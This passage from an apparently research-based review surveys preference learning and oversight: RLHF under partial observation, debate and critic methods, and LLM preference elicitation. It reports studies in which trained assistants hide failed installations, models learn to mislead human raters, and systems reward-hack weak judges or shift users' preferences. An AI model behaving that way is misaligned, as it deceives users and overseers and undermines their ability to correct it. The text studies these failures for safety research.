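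He concludes that competition will probably push AI systems towards maximising expected utility, mostly in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. Incomplete preferences could therefore survive in a capable system, but they might also erode during training, so developers who rely on them for safety would need to check for them afterwards.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for acting rationally. It isn't sufficient because the theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. They think that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A system with a narrow job could then have consistent preferences within that job without one utility function for everything.

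Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that a preference carries too little information to extend to new situations, because it leaves out the person's reasons. Alice may penalise grass because wheels damage the lawn, or because they slip on it. The robot would take the same routes in training either way, but the first reason would also apply to flower beds and the second to ice. They propose modelling a person's decision in three steps: judging the options by each of the person's values, combining those judgements where possible, and then choosing. The robot would still have to learn Alice's reasons and could get them wrong. But if it knew that she wanted it back undamaged, it could work out that lava was bad without ever having been given a reward for lava.

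### What caution costs when everything is unfamiliar

The robot could be cautious in Lavaland without giving up much because only 5% of each test map was lava. If unfamiliar cells were scattered at random, about 60% of ten-step routes would avoid them at that density, but only about one in a thousand would if half the map were unfamiliar. A robot following the worst-case rule would then have almost no familiar routes to choose from, and it would probably stay at its starting position if that position were worth zero.

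Standing still may not be safe either. The off-switch game gives switching off a value of 0, which is reasonable for a delivery robot on a pavement. But Benavoli and colleagues point out that an aeroplane's autopilot can switch off safely only if a qualified pilot is there to take over.

Asking for help also becomes less useful, because a human who has never seen the terrain may do no better than a coin toss. In the example with payoffs of +10 and −10, waiting for her decision would then be worth 1, while acting at once would be worth 2. She and the robot may also disagree about the facts. Benavoli and colleagues accept an objection from Garber and others that the guarantees for deference fail if the human and the AI system hold different beliefs. If Alice mistakes the lava for red gravel, she will allow the robot to cross it, even if the robot has inferred her values perfectly.

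The remaining option is to find out by trying. In the same example, a test that revealed whether the action was good would be worth running as long as the loss from running it was below 4. The robot might roll a cheap probe onto the strange ground and see whether the probe melts. However, the worst-case rule that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used counts the possible loss of the probe but not the value of what the robot could learn from it. A robot that follows this rule will never learn about new terrain unless Alice sets aside equipment she is willing to lose.

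## Human feedback on AI behaviour that raters see only in part

Alice wrote her robot's reward function by hand and could watch where the robot drove. Nobody knows how to write down what makes an essay or software good, so developers of language models often use RLHF, which learns a reward function from people's judgements. Those people usually see much less of the system's work than Alice saw of her robot's route.

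In RLHF, developers show raters two examples of a system's behaviour, such as two answers to the same question, and ask which is better. They then fit a reward function to the choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, so that behaviour gets a higher reward the more often raters choose it. The function can also score behaviour nobody has rated. Finally, the developers have the system produce many new outputs, score them with the function, and adjust the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

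This procedure assumes that raters know what happened in the cases they compare. If they do, and they choose as the formula predicts, enough comparisons determine the value of every possible course of events, except for a constant that doesn't affect which is best. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when raters have to guess.

### Comparing what the rater believes happened

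Call everything the system does in one attempt at a task a run, $s$. Its return $G(s)$ is its total reward by the rater's own standards. The rater sees only an observation $o$, such as a log file, and $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability she gives to run $s$ after seeing it. The return she expects is

$$\bar{G}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

and she chooses between observations by the Bradley–Terry formula, with these expected returns in place of utilities:

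$$P(o \text{ over } o') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(\bar{G}(o) - \bar{G}(o'))}}$$

where a higher $\beta$ means that she picks the better-looking one more consistently. Ordinary RLHF then treats $\bar{G}(o)$ as the value of what really happened.

In one example, an AI assistant installs a driver and can then try to install a program that depends on it. The driver is worth 1 to the user, and a working program adds 10. A failed attempt to install the program subtracts 5, or 6 if the assistant suppresses the error message. The rater reads only the log. If it doesn't mention the program, she thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure and that it never tried.

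| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Return the rater expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver and program both work | two successes | 11 | 11 |
| Program fails, error reported | one success, one error | −4 | −4 |
| Program fails, error hidden | one success | −5 | −2 |
| Assistant stops after the driver | one success | 1 | −2 |

The last two logs are identical, so the rater values both at the average of −5 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, she chooses the hidden failure over the reported one 88% of the time. If she had known what happened, she would have chosen it only 27% of the time.

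Suppose the program installs successfully on half of all attempts. The averages for the assistant's three main strategies are then:

| Strategy | Fitted reward | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Try to install the program and report any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try to install it and hide any error | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Stop after the driver | −2.0 | 1.0 |

Training on the fitted reward produces an assistant that hides its errors, although the user would be better off with one that reports them. This can happen even when the rater suspects hidden failures, because hiding scores higher unless she puts the chance of one above 5/6, or about 83%. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated assistants on such choices, the behaviour switched at the calculated point.

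### Hiding failures and proving successes

Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. Compared with the truly best policy, the system gets a higher fitted reward and makes the rater overestimate its results by more on average. In this example, the rater overestimates a hidden failure by 3, and hidden failures occur half the time, so the average overestimate is 1.5, compared with 0 for an assistant that reports its errors.

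A more suspicious rater can cause the opposite failure, overjustification, in which the system corrects the rater's underestimates even when doing so makes the outcome worse. Suppose the program installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the rater is 90% sure that a log with no mention of it hides a failure. The assistant should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1, but the rater would value that log at −4.4. Trying to install the program and reporting the result is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly. Training therefore produces an assistant that keeps attempting an installation that will probably fail, because reporting the result shows the rater that no failure is hidden. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an hour-long meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

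They prove that if a given run always produces the same observation, and the policy that RLHF favours isn't truly the best, that policy must show at least one of these two failures relative to a truly best policy that RLHF would reject. The same applies to direct preference optimisation, a variant that trains the system on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward function.

The rater's mistakes would average out if she knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly from that. For example, if she knew that the assistant hides every failure, she would take a missing message as a sign of failure. But training changes the assistant's behaviour, and she may still judge it by its old behaviour.

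### More approval without more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether real raters would be misled in this way. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. They asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per answer and the programmers had ten. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward functions, one fitted to judgements of similar answers and one to people's general preferences between chatbots.

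| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of answers that were actually correct barely changed. With the task-specific reward, readers were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random between the two possible answers.

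The readers had the full passage and the programmers could run the code, but they didn't have time to check everything. They did make an effort, since the readers used their full three minutes and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more coherent, and the faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the raters' own simple tests.

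As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. The answers became more accurate, and the wrong ones misled raters far less often. This suggests that the reward functions caused the problem, not a faulty training procedure. However, the programming reward imitated the students' habits by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests, rather than being fitted to human comparisons. The models were also small by today's standards, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current systems.

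### Modelling the rater's beliefs

If developers knew what raters believe on seeing each log, they could use those beliefs to fit the reward function instead of assuming that raters know the truth. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, this method would recover the true return up to a constant exactly when any two reward functions whose returns differ by more than a constant would lead the rater to make different choices. If two reward functions lead to the same choices, their returns differ, apart from a constant, by an element of $\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$. Here $\ker \mathbf{B}$ contains the changes to the returns that average to zero under the rater's beliefs for every observation, and $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ contains the returns that some reward function can produce.

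The installation example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages beforehand. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, her choices show only that they are worth 11 on average. Both could be worth 11, or one could be worth 1 and the other 21. Even with a perfect model of the rater, a developer who happened to fit the second pair of values might train the assistant to switch off error messages.

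In a similar example, the assistant can choose to print a long report of its success. Here the true return can be recovered, because a run's return is the sum of the rewards for its steps, and comparisons between clear logs provide the information missing from the unclear log.

Lang and colleagues tested the remedy on four versions of these examples with simulated raters. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four. Modelling the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three, but they attribute one of those successes to luck, because the comparisons had not determined which policy was best. In the fourth, which used the numbers above, the assistant still hid its errors. They also prove that when the true return can be recovered, a small enough error in the model of the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return.

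The main difficulty with real raters is finding out what they believe. Nobody reading a log of several thousand lines assigns a probability to every possible run. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) therefore models the rater as having beliefs about a smaller number of features, such as whether the program works. Raters may also judge behaviour partly by what they expect the system to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming people to think differently about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. Two raters with the same values and the same log could thus give opposite answers, and developers would need to know what each rater thought of the agent to interpret the difference.

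### Giving raters more to look at

A simpler idea is to show raters everything. This would fix the installation example, where the problem comes from one missing message. It would have helped Wen and colleagues' readers little, because they already had more text than they could check in three minutes. Lang and colleagues mention a compromise in which raters examine a few runs completely, at high cost, and many others only in part.

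More information can also make people more confident in wrong answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave two groups long answers from GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check the claims. After their research, both groups were more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong.

In another study, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people discuss difficult questions with GPT-4, which by itself answered 75% correctly. They told participants that the system was right most of the time but not always. Half of the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. This gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. Oversight is most needed on those questions, so the result is more useful than the lack of an overall advantage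 would suggest, but any gain there has to be weighed against the accuracy people lose by doubting correct answers.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people with an AI assistant had outperformed both the assistant and people working alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants did worse when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the assistant. They may simply have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and trusted the assistant when they didn't. This strategy works as long as people know things the system doesn't, which becomes rarer as systems improve.

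### Adding a critic

The rater could get help finding mistakes in the raw material, instead of getting more of it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this with AI judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. A second copy of that model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct.

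The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five model pairings. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions, which matters for training because rewarding a system for wrong answers leads it to produce more of them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference to the verdicts.

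In the other two pairings the critic had no effect. It was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so it had little to add. The judges also checked less when they had a critic. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, one judge had worked through the solution itself in 67–82% without a critic but only 16–31% with one, when it mostly summarised what the critic had said.

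Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the more capable models were also the ones that benefited. But developers can test for both conditions before relying on a critic, at least on tasks with known answers. For tasks beyond everyone's competence, they would have to assume that a critic that is reliable on tasks they can check is also reliable on those they can't.

### Letting two systems argue

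In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Earlier studies found the clearest benefits when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. The installation example poses a similar problem, and an opponent could have pointed out the missing error message. Results have been mixed when the judge can see everything.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules. They recruited 507 people for five experiments, selected so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. In the main experiment, people chose between two statements before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their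 accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

These results are encouraging but weaker than they first appear. The people who read debates started below 50% accuracy, so they would have improved even if the debates had only confused them into guessing. The percentages imply about 92 people, so the final figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 points and isn't clearly better than guessing. The people with a single adviser started with higher accuracy and had fewer mistakes to correct. Combining several people's votes after the debates raised accuracy to about 65%.

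AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so the experiment mainly tests whether debate misleads a fairly competent judge, and is a weaker test of whether it can help an ignorant one.

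It is also easier for a judge to get one verdict right than to stay accurate while a system trains against it for thousands of rounds. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this with competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is RLHF with a language model in place of the human rater. When a weaker model judged the solutions alone, its ratings kept rising while the share of correct solutions peaked and then fell, because the system had learned to influence the judge without solving the problem. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

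Kenton and colleagues then trained the same system to also play a critic, rewarding the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when they trained on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. On tasks with no answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment.

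The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing long critiques, so Kenton and colleagues had to cap them at 150 words or fewer. They had instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it got no reward for agreeing. When the judge was deliberately weakened, the critic often invented errors, and letting the first player reply helped. Replies had made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, which involved no training. Mathematics also has definite answers, and a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one on questions such as whether a policy is fair.

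### Judging the steps as well as the result

All of these methods reward a result that looks right, but a rater could also judge how the system got there. Kenton and colleagues point out that this would make the judge's task easier. Their judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct. A flawed solution can still end in the right answer, so a judge who found a flaw in the reasoning still had to solve the problem. A judge who was assessing the reasoning could reject the solution for the flaw alone.

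Showing raters the steps isn't enough. Kenton and colleagues also had the system write its solutions in numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than it did without the steps and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format interfered with the system's mathematics. The judge still scored only the final answer, so this didn't fully test judging the process. In Wen and colleagues' study, readers saw an argument for each answer, and training made the arguments for wrong answers more convincing. If developers reward steps that look sound, a system may learn to make its steps look sound whether or not they are.

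Judging steps works better when a step is clearly wrong regardless of its result. A rater who could see the assistant's commands could penalise it for switching off error messages even when the installation succeeded. Her ratings would then differ between the two kinds of success that looked identical in the log. She would still have to find that command, which is easy in a run of three steps but not in one of several thousand.

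## Language models that answer on a person's behalf

In RLHF, people make the comparisons themselves, even when they see only part of what a system did. Some newer assistants need much less input. A traveller might write that she wants a cheap flight but would pay somewhat more for a much shorter one. A language model turns her description into numbers or choices, and a program uses them to pick one flight out of hundreds. She avoids a long interview, but the model has to infer how she would have answered it.

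### From a description to a decision

*LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of this procedure. In LISTEN-U, the language model gives each attribute a weight, such as one for price and one for travel time, and a program finds the option with the highest weighted sum. The model then reads a full description of that option, criticises it and revises the weights. In LISTEN-T, the model picks a favourite from each of several small random batches, then chooses among the favourites. One test involved 4,938 possible exam timetables for a university. LISTEN-U did best when a weighted sum fitted the person's own ranking well, but LISTEN-T was more reliable across tasks.

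Other systems keep asking the person questions. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate free-form replies into comparisons between outcomes, then fits a utility function to these and uses it to decide which options to try next. PEBOL, from *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024), keeps a probability distribution over how much the person would like each item and uses it to choose the next question. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025), language models answer for bidders in auctions of bundles of goods. In simulations, the best design reached approximately efficient results with a fifth as many queries as a classical method. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*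 (2025) applies a similar idea to assigning places on university courses.

Most of these systems treat the model's answers as reflecting a single stable utility function. If the answers don't reflect one, the recommendation may depend on which question the developer asked.

### Asking for the same value in two ways

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this assumption with two kinds of question. One asks for the most that the user would pay for an item. The other gives two items with their listed prices and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. The hypothesis is that every item $x$ has a fixed dollar value $U(x)$, and that an offer of $x$ at price $p$ is worth

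$$U(x) - p$$

Suppose the model puts the traveller's maximum at $400 for flight X, listed at $300, and at $520 for flight Y, listed at $350. Flight Y should then be better by

$$(520 - 350) - (400 - 300) = 170 - 100 = 70$$

dollars. If the direct question yields $30, the discrepancy is $40, or about 12% of the average listed price. Y is better on either figure. But if Y turned out to have a $50 baggage fee, an assistant using the maximum prices would still book Y, while one using the direct answer would book X.

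Another check compares the direct answer about offers X and Y with the sum of two answers involving a third offer, M. If M is better than X by $20 and Y is better than M by $25, then Y should be better than X by $45. For the overall test, Ford and colleagues find the dollar values that best fit all the answers together, without assuming how a flight's value depends on its features, and measure the typical error that remains. They then check whether random variation between repeated answers could explain an error of that size.

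Six models answered 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, with each question asked 15 times. Each kind of item had three user descriptions, so each model took nine overall tests. Five models failed all nine, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed four. The table gives the average remaining error as a percentage of listed prices, followed by how often each check found a statistically clear disagreement.

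| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Maximum prices disagree with direct answer | Path disagrees with direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 65% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 88% | 55% |
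| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 42% | 6% |

The errors for flights were between $8 and $18, which would matter only when two flights were nearly tied. For hotels they were between $104 and $247. For each model, the maximum prices and the direct answer clearly favoured different offers in one to six of the 48 comparisons.

Qwen's errors were not especially small, even though it looks the most consistent in the last two columns. Its average error for apartments was $65, compared with $38 for Claude, yet Qwen passed all three apartment tests and Claude failed all three. Qwen's answers varied more between repetitions, so the test could not rule out chance. More repetitions might average out some of that error, but an assistant that asks each question only once would still have all of it. A developer choosing between models should therefore look at the size of the errors as well as the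 number of failed tests.

The hotel figures warrant some caution. The hotels had half a star, 2.8 stars or five stars, at $100, $550 or $1,000 a night, so some of the offers were bizarre. The hypothesis also assumes that an extra dollar matters equally however much the user is already paying. A traveller who minds the thousandth dollar more than the hundredth could answer both kinds of question sensibly and still fail the test. Such a preference seems less likely to explain the disagreements about flights, where the sums were smaller.

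Breaking a hard comparison into many easy ones did not help. Ford and colleagues divided four changes, such as a longer flight, into smaller and smaller steps. With two steps, the models' average discrepancies ranged from 0.5% to 8.3% of the price, and with 16 steps, from 10.5% to 36.2%. Four changes are too few to establish how fast the errors grow, but the results suggest that adding up many small answers is risky.

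A model's choices can also depend on how a scenario is worded. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, inferred the value of hotel features from models' choices between rooms at different prices. When they rephrased the scenarios, the values barely changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro but varied more for GPT-4o. For Llama 3.3 70B, the values of some features varied so widely that some were negative.

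### Consistent answers can still be wrong

If the traveller has a definite dollar value for each flight, the $40 discrepancy shows that at least one answer misrepresents her, but not which one. Ford and colleagues collected no answers from people, so they could not compare the models' figures with anyone's actual preferences.

Passing every check wouldn't show that the answers were faithful either. If a model answers as if every traveller would pay $20 to save an hour, its answers could be consistent and still be badly wrong for someone who would pay $60.

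People might also fail these checks. Those who chose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one were inconsistent in much the same way. Ford and colleagues propose asking the people who wrote the descriptions the same questions. This would show whether the models are less consistent than the people they represent, and which kind of question brings the models' answers closer to people's own. But if the traveller has never thought about what an hour is worth to her, the model would be constructing a preference she might otherwise have constructed herself.

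### Stating preferences or showing choices

A person could give an assistant examples of past choices instead of describing their preferences. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two approaches in an online experiment with 267 American adults. Each participant chose between 13 pairs of lotteries for money. With those choices still visible, they then wrote instructions for an AI system that would make similar choices for them. Some of their pay depended on the AI system's choices, so they had a reason to write useful instructions. Afterward, they made 13 new choices themselves.

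For each participant, Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the 13 earlier choices and another copy the written instructions. They counted how many of the new choices each copy predicted correctly.

| What the AI system received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| The participant's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
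| Instructions that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

The difference between choices and instructions is statistically clear but small, about 0.4 of a question out of 13. From the 65% baseline, however, the choices added 9 percentage points and the instructions only 6. Two earlier choices matched the instructions if they came from the harder questions or from those designed to reveal violations of expected utility. Two choices from easy questions, where almost everyone agrees, raised the rate only to 68%.

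Instructions written by Claude predicted nearly as well as the raw choices, so text can convey the information in those choices. The participants apparently found it hard to put their preferences into words. They wrote 239 characters on average, and Claude wrote 1,546. The advantage over the participants' instructions depends on the writer, because instructions written by GPT-5.4 predicted no better than theirs.

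The difficulty was greater for people whose choices departed from expected utility. Someone might prefer a certain $40 to an 80% chance of $60, but prefer a 20% chance of $60 to a 25% chance of $40. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so the independence axiom requires the same preference in both. Each additional pattern of this kind reduced the accuracy of predictions from instructions by 4.1 percentage points and of predictions from choices by 2.6. People with such preferences have more to explain in their instructions, while an assistant can copy a pattern from their choices even if they have never noticed it.

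Choices were more informative for 46% of participants, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants could not reliably tell which suited them. Ellis and Huang asked them to pick one of the two AI systems to act for them. Among those for whom one system was more accurate, only 56% picked it, which isn't clearly better than chance.

The experiment gave showing one advantage, because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. It also used sums of money with known probabilities, which are among the easiest outcomes to describe. Written preferences may help more when the outcomes are new, because they can include reasons, such as a bad back that makes long flights painful.

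An assistant also has to interpret people's choices, because they depend on what other options are available. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a choice between free trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee, where 70% of people prefer Paris and 30% London. Adding a London trip without coffee might raise the share choosing London with coffee to 40%. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to three options can't produce this increase, because under it a new option can only reduce the shares of the old ones. An assistant that relied on the formula would conclude that people had come to like London more. The paper's model allows for such effects and predicted human choices better than the standard formula on four datasets.

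### When interaction changes what people want

So far the traveller's preferences have stayed fixed while the assistant tried to learn them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that this is unrealistic for an assistant she uses every day. They start from three claims about preferences:

- People have several layers of preference, from passing wants and practical goals to commitments and values, and these can conflict.
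- Preferences in every layer change over time.
- People form preferences partly through interaction, including the questions that researchers or machines use to learn them.

If they are right, an assistant that asks about preferences is also helping to form them. Kanwal and Tran therefore include the person in the system that the assistant affects. Let $x_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, $\theta_t$ the person's preferences and $b_t$ their beliefs. Then

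$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

where $a_t$ is what the assistant does and $m_t$ is how it presents options and asks questions. An assistant that developers train to increase satisfaction can now succeed in two ways. It can find better flights, or it can lead the traveller to want flights that are easier to find. Her ratings would rise in both cases.

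*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that talking to an AI can change people's preferences. In two experiments, people said whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI chatbot, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other. After five minutes with the chatbot, people were more willing to choose AI next time, even if they had originally asked for a human. In a 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with AI shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal.

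The random assignment makes this good evidence that the conversations caused the change. It is weaker evidence of harm, because some people may have learned that the chatbot was more helpful than they expected. The studies also measured whom people wanted to talk to, not whether an assistant changes someone's taste in flights or apartments.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran don't think an assistant can avoid influencing people. They propose five constraints on how it may influence them, but leave open how to measure or set those constraints.

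| Constraint | What it requires | What makes it hard to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The assistant does not set passing wants against deeper commitments | Someone has to identify the layers and measure the conflict |
| Reflective endorsement | The person does not regret the result at the end | The assistant may have shaped the preferences by which they judge it |
| Bounded influence | Preferences do not shift too far or too fast | The shift has to be measured against life without the assistant, or with a different one |
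| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind the person's preferences do not grow | Someone has to decide what counts as an error |
| Empowerment | The assistant keeps options open when it is unsure what the person wants | Options depend on the person's beliefs and wants as well as their circumstances |

Reflective endorsement is not enough by itself, because people whose wants have changed may approve of the result, like the friends in Paul's vampire example. Bounded influence partly addresses this problem. Suppose a traveller's weight on comfort would rise over a year from 0.30 to 0.32 if she used an ordinary list of flights, and to 0.45 if she used the assistant. The assistant's influence is 0.45 − 0.32 = 0.13, which a limit of 0.10 would rule out.

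However, Kanwal and Tran's formula compares average preferences with and without the assistant. If the assistant were equally likely to raise or lower a traveller's preference weight by 0.2, the average would not change and the measured influence would be zero. A safer measure would compare the whole range of results. Kanwal and Tran also acknowledge that a person's preferences without intervention are a poor standard when they come from addiction or discrimination, since a good assistant might then need to change them.

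A stricter rule, which Kanwal and Tran attribute to Carroll and others, allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might come to have. Doing nothing always satisfies the rule, and in realistic cases it may often be the only policy that does.

Developers could adopt simpler safeguards without settling these questions. An assistant could ask the model for each important value in two ways and consult the person whenever the answers favour different options. It could also show the person a few difficult choices, draft a description of their preferences from those choices and let them correct it. People seem to want this involvement. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults, and many were happy for AI to do much of the work but wanted to keep oversight or the final decision.

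A traveller's right to make the final decision protects her less if the assistant has already chosen the three flights she sees, or has gradually changed what she looks for. Developers could detect such changes by recording her preferences before she starts using the assistant, then comparing how they change with how preferences change among similar people randomly assigned to a plain list of flights. A company that earns more when customers choose expensive flights would have little reason to publish the result, so the comparison would be more trustworthy if someone outside the company ran it.

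## Preferences elicited from language models themselves

An assistant that books flights answers questions about somebody else's preferences. Researchers can also put such questions to a language model with no user in mind and check whether the answers fit a utility function. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, and concluded that language models have coherent value systems of their own. Experiments in 2026 also found orderly rankings, but the rankings predicted much less of the models' behaviour than that conclusion suggests. (Saying that a model "prefers" an outcome means here only that it picks that outcome more often.)

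### One short sentence per outcome

The outcomes include "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "You become the Chief Technology Officer of Google". Mazeika and colleagues showed the model two outcomes at a time as options A and B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and told it to reply with a single letter. Because a model's replies vary, they asked most questions ten times, and they put the options in both orders.

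The model has to fill in whatever the description of an outcome leaves out. A language model can't paddle a kayak, so "you" might mean the model or a person it imagines. Poverty might fall because poor countries grew richer or because a famine killed the poorest people. Savage's tennis racket raises the same problem, since its value depends on whether the afternoon includes any tennis. The missing details may also change with the other option. One question compares saving OpenAI's model weights from deletion with saving a child from a terminal illness. In that comparison, saving the weights seems to imply that the child dies, but it wouldn't if the other option were a kayak. A single number for each outcome can't capture this dependence on the other option.

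500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and asking about each pair ten times in each order would take about 2.5 million replies. Mazeika and colleagues therefore started with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often. They fitted a Thurstone model, then repeatedly added pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated average utilities and had appeared in few comparisons, refitting the model after each round. The prenatal-testing algorithm also chose its questions adaptively, but it included only those that could change a woman's decision, whereas Mazeika and colleagues wanted to rank all the outcomes.

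### Picking A both times

Reversing the order of the options sometimes reversed the choice. Mazeika and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money:

| Sum of money | Choice with the money as option A | Choice with the car as option A |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | car | car |
| $3,000 | money | car |
| $10,000 | money | money |

At $3,000 the model picked option A in both orders of the two options. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt allows only two replies. Averaging over the two orders counts such a pair of answers as a 50% preference. Across many models, this averaging made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices that the researchers had not used in the fitting.

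The better fit supports averaging, but it doesn't show whether the model is indifferent between the options or unable to rank them. Savage's bonus test could. If the car is worth exactly $3,000 to the model, the model should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it kept picking A in both orders at $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, it would have no ranking of cars and money over that range. The three sums in the example are too far apart to distinguish these cases, and the Thurstone model would record a tie in both.

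### More capable models give more coherent answers

Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Models with higher scores were more likely to pick the same outcome regardless of the order in which the two were presented. They also produced fewer cycles, in which a model picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Choosing at random would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced them in under 1%. For more capable models, a fitted utility function also more accurately predicted choices that were not used to fit it.

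GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions after a long software task. More capable models also had more similar preferences to each other. The researchers suggest that this is because developers train them on overlapping data.

This is good evidence that the answers aren't haphazard, but coherence doesn't show what the ranking measures. A program that always picked the alphabetically first option would never produce a cycle, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. Similarly, a language model might pick whatever a pleasant assistant in a story would. The more capable models are also better at reading questions and following instructions, which would make their answers more consistent even if their values were no more developed.

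### Whether the numbers work for gambles

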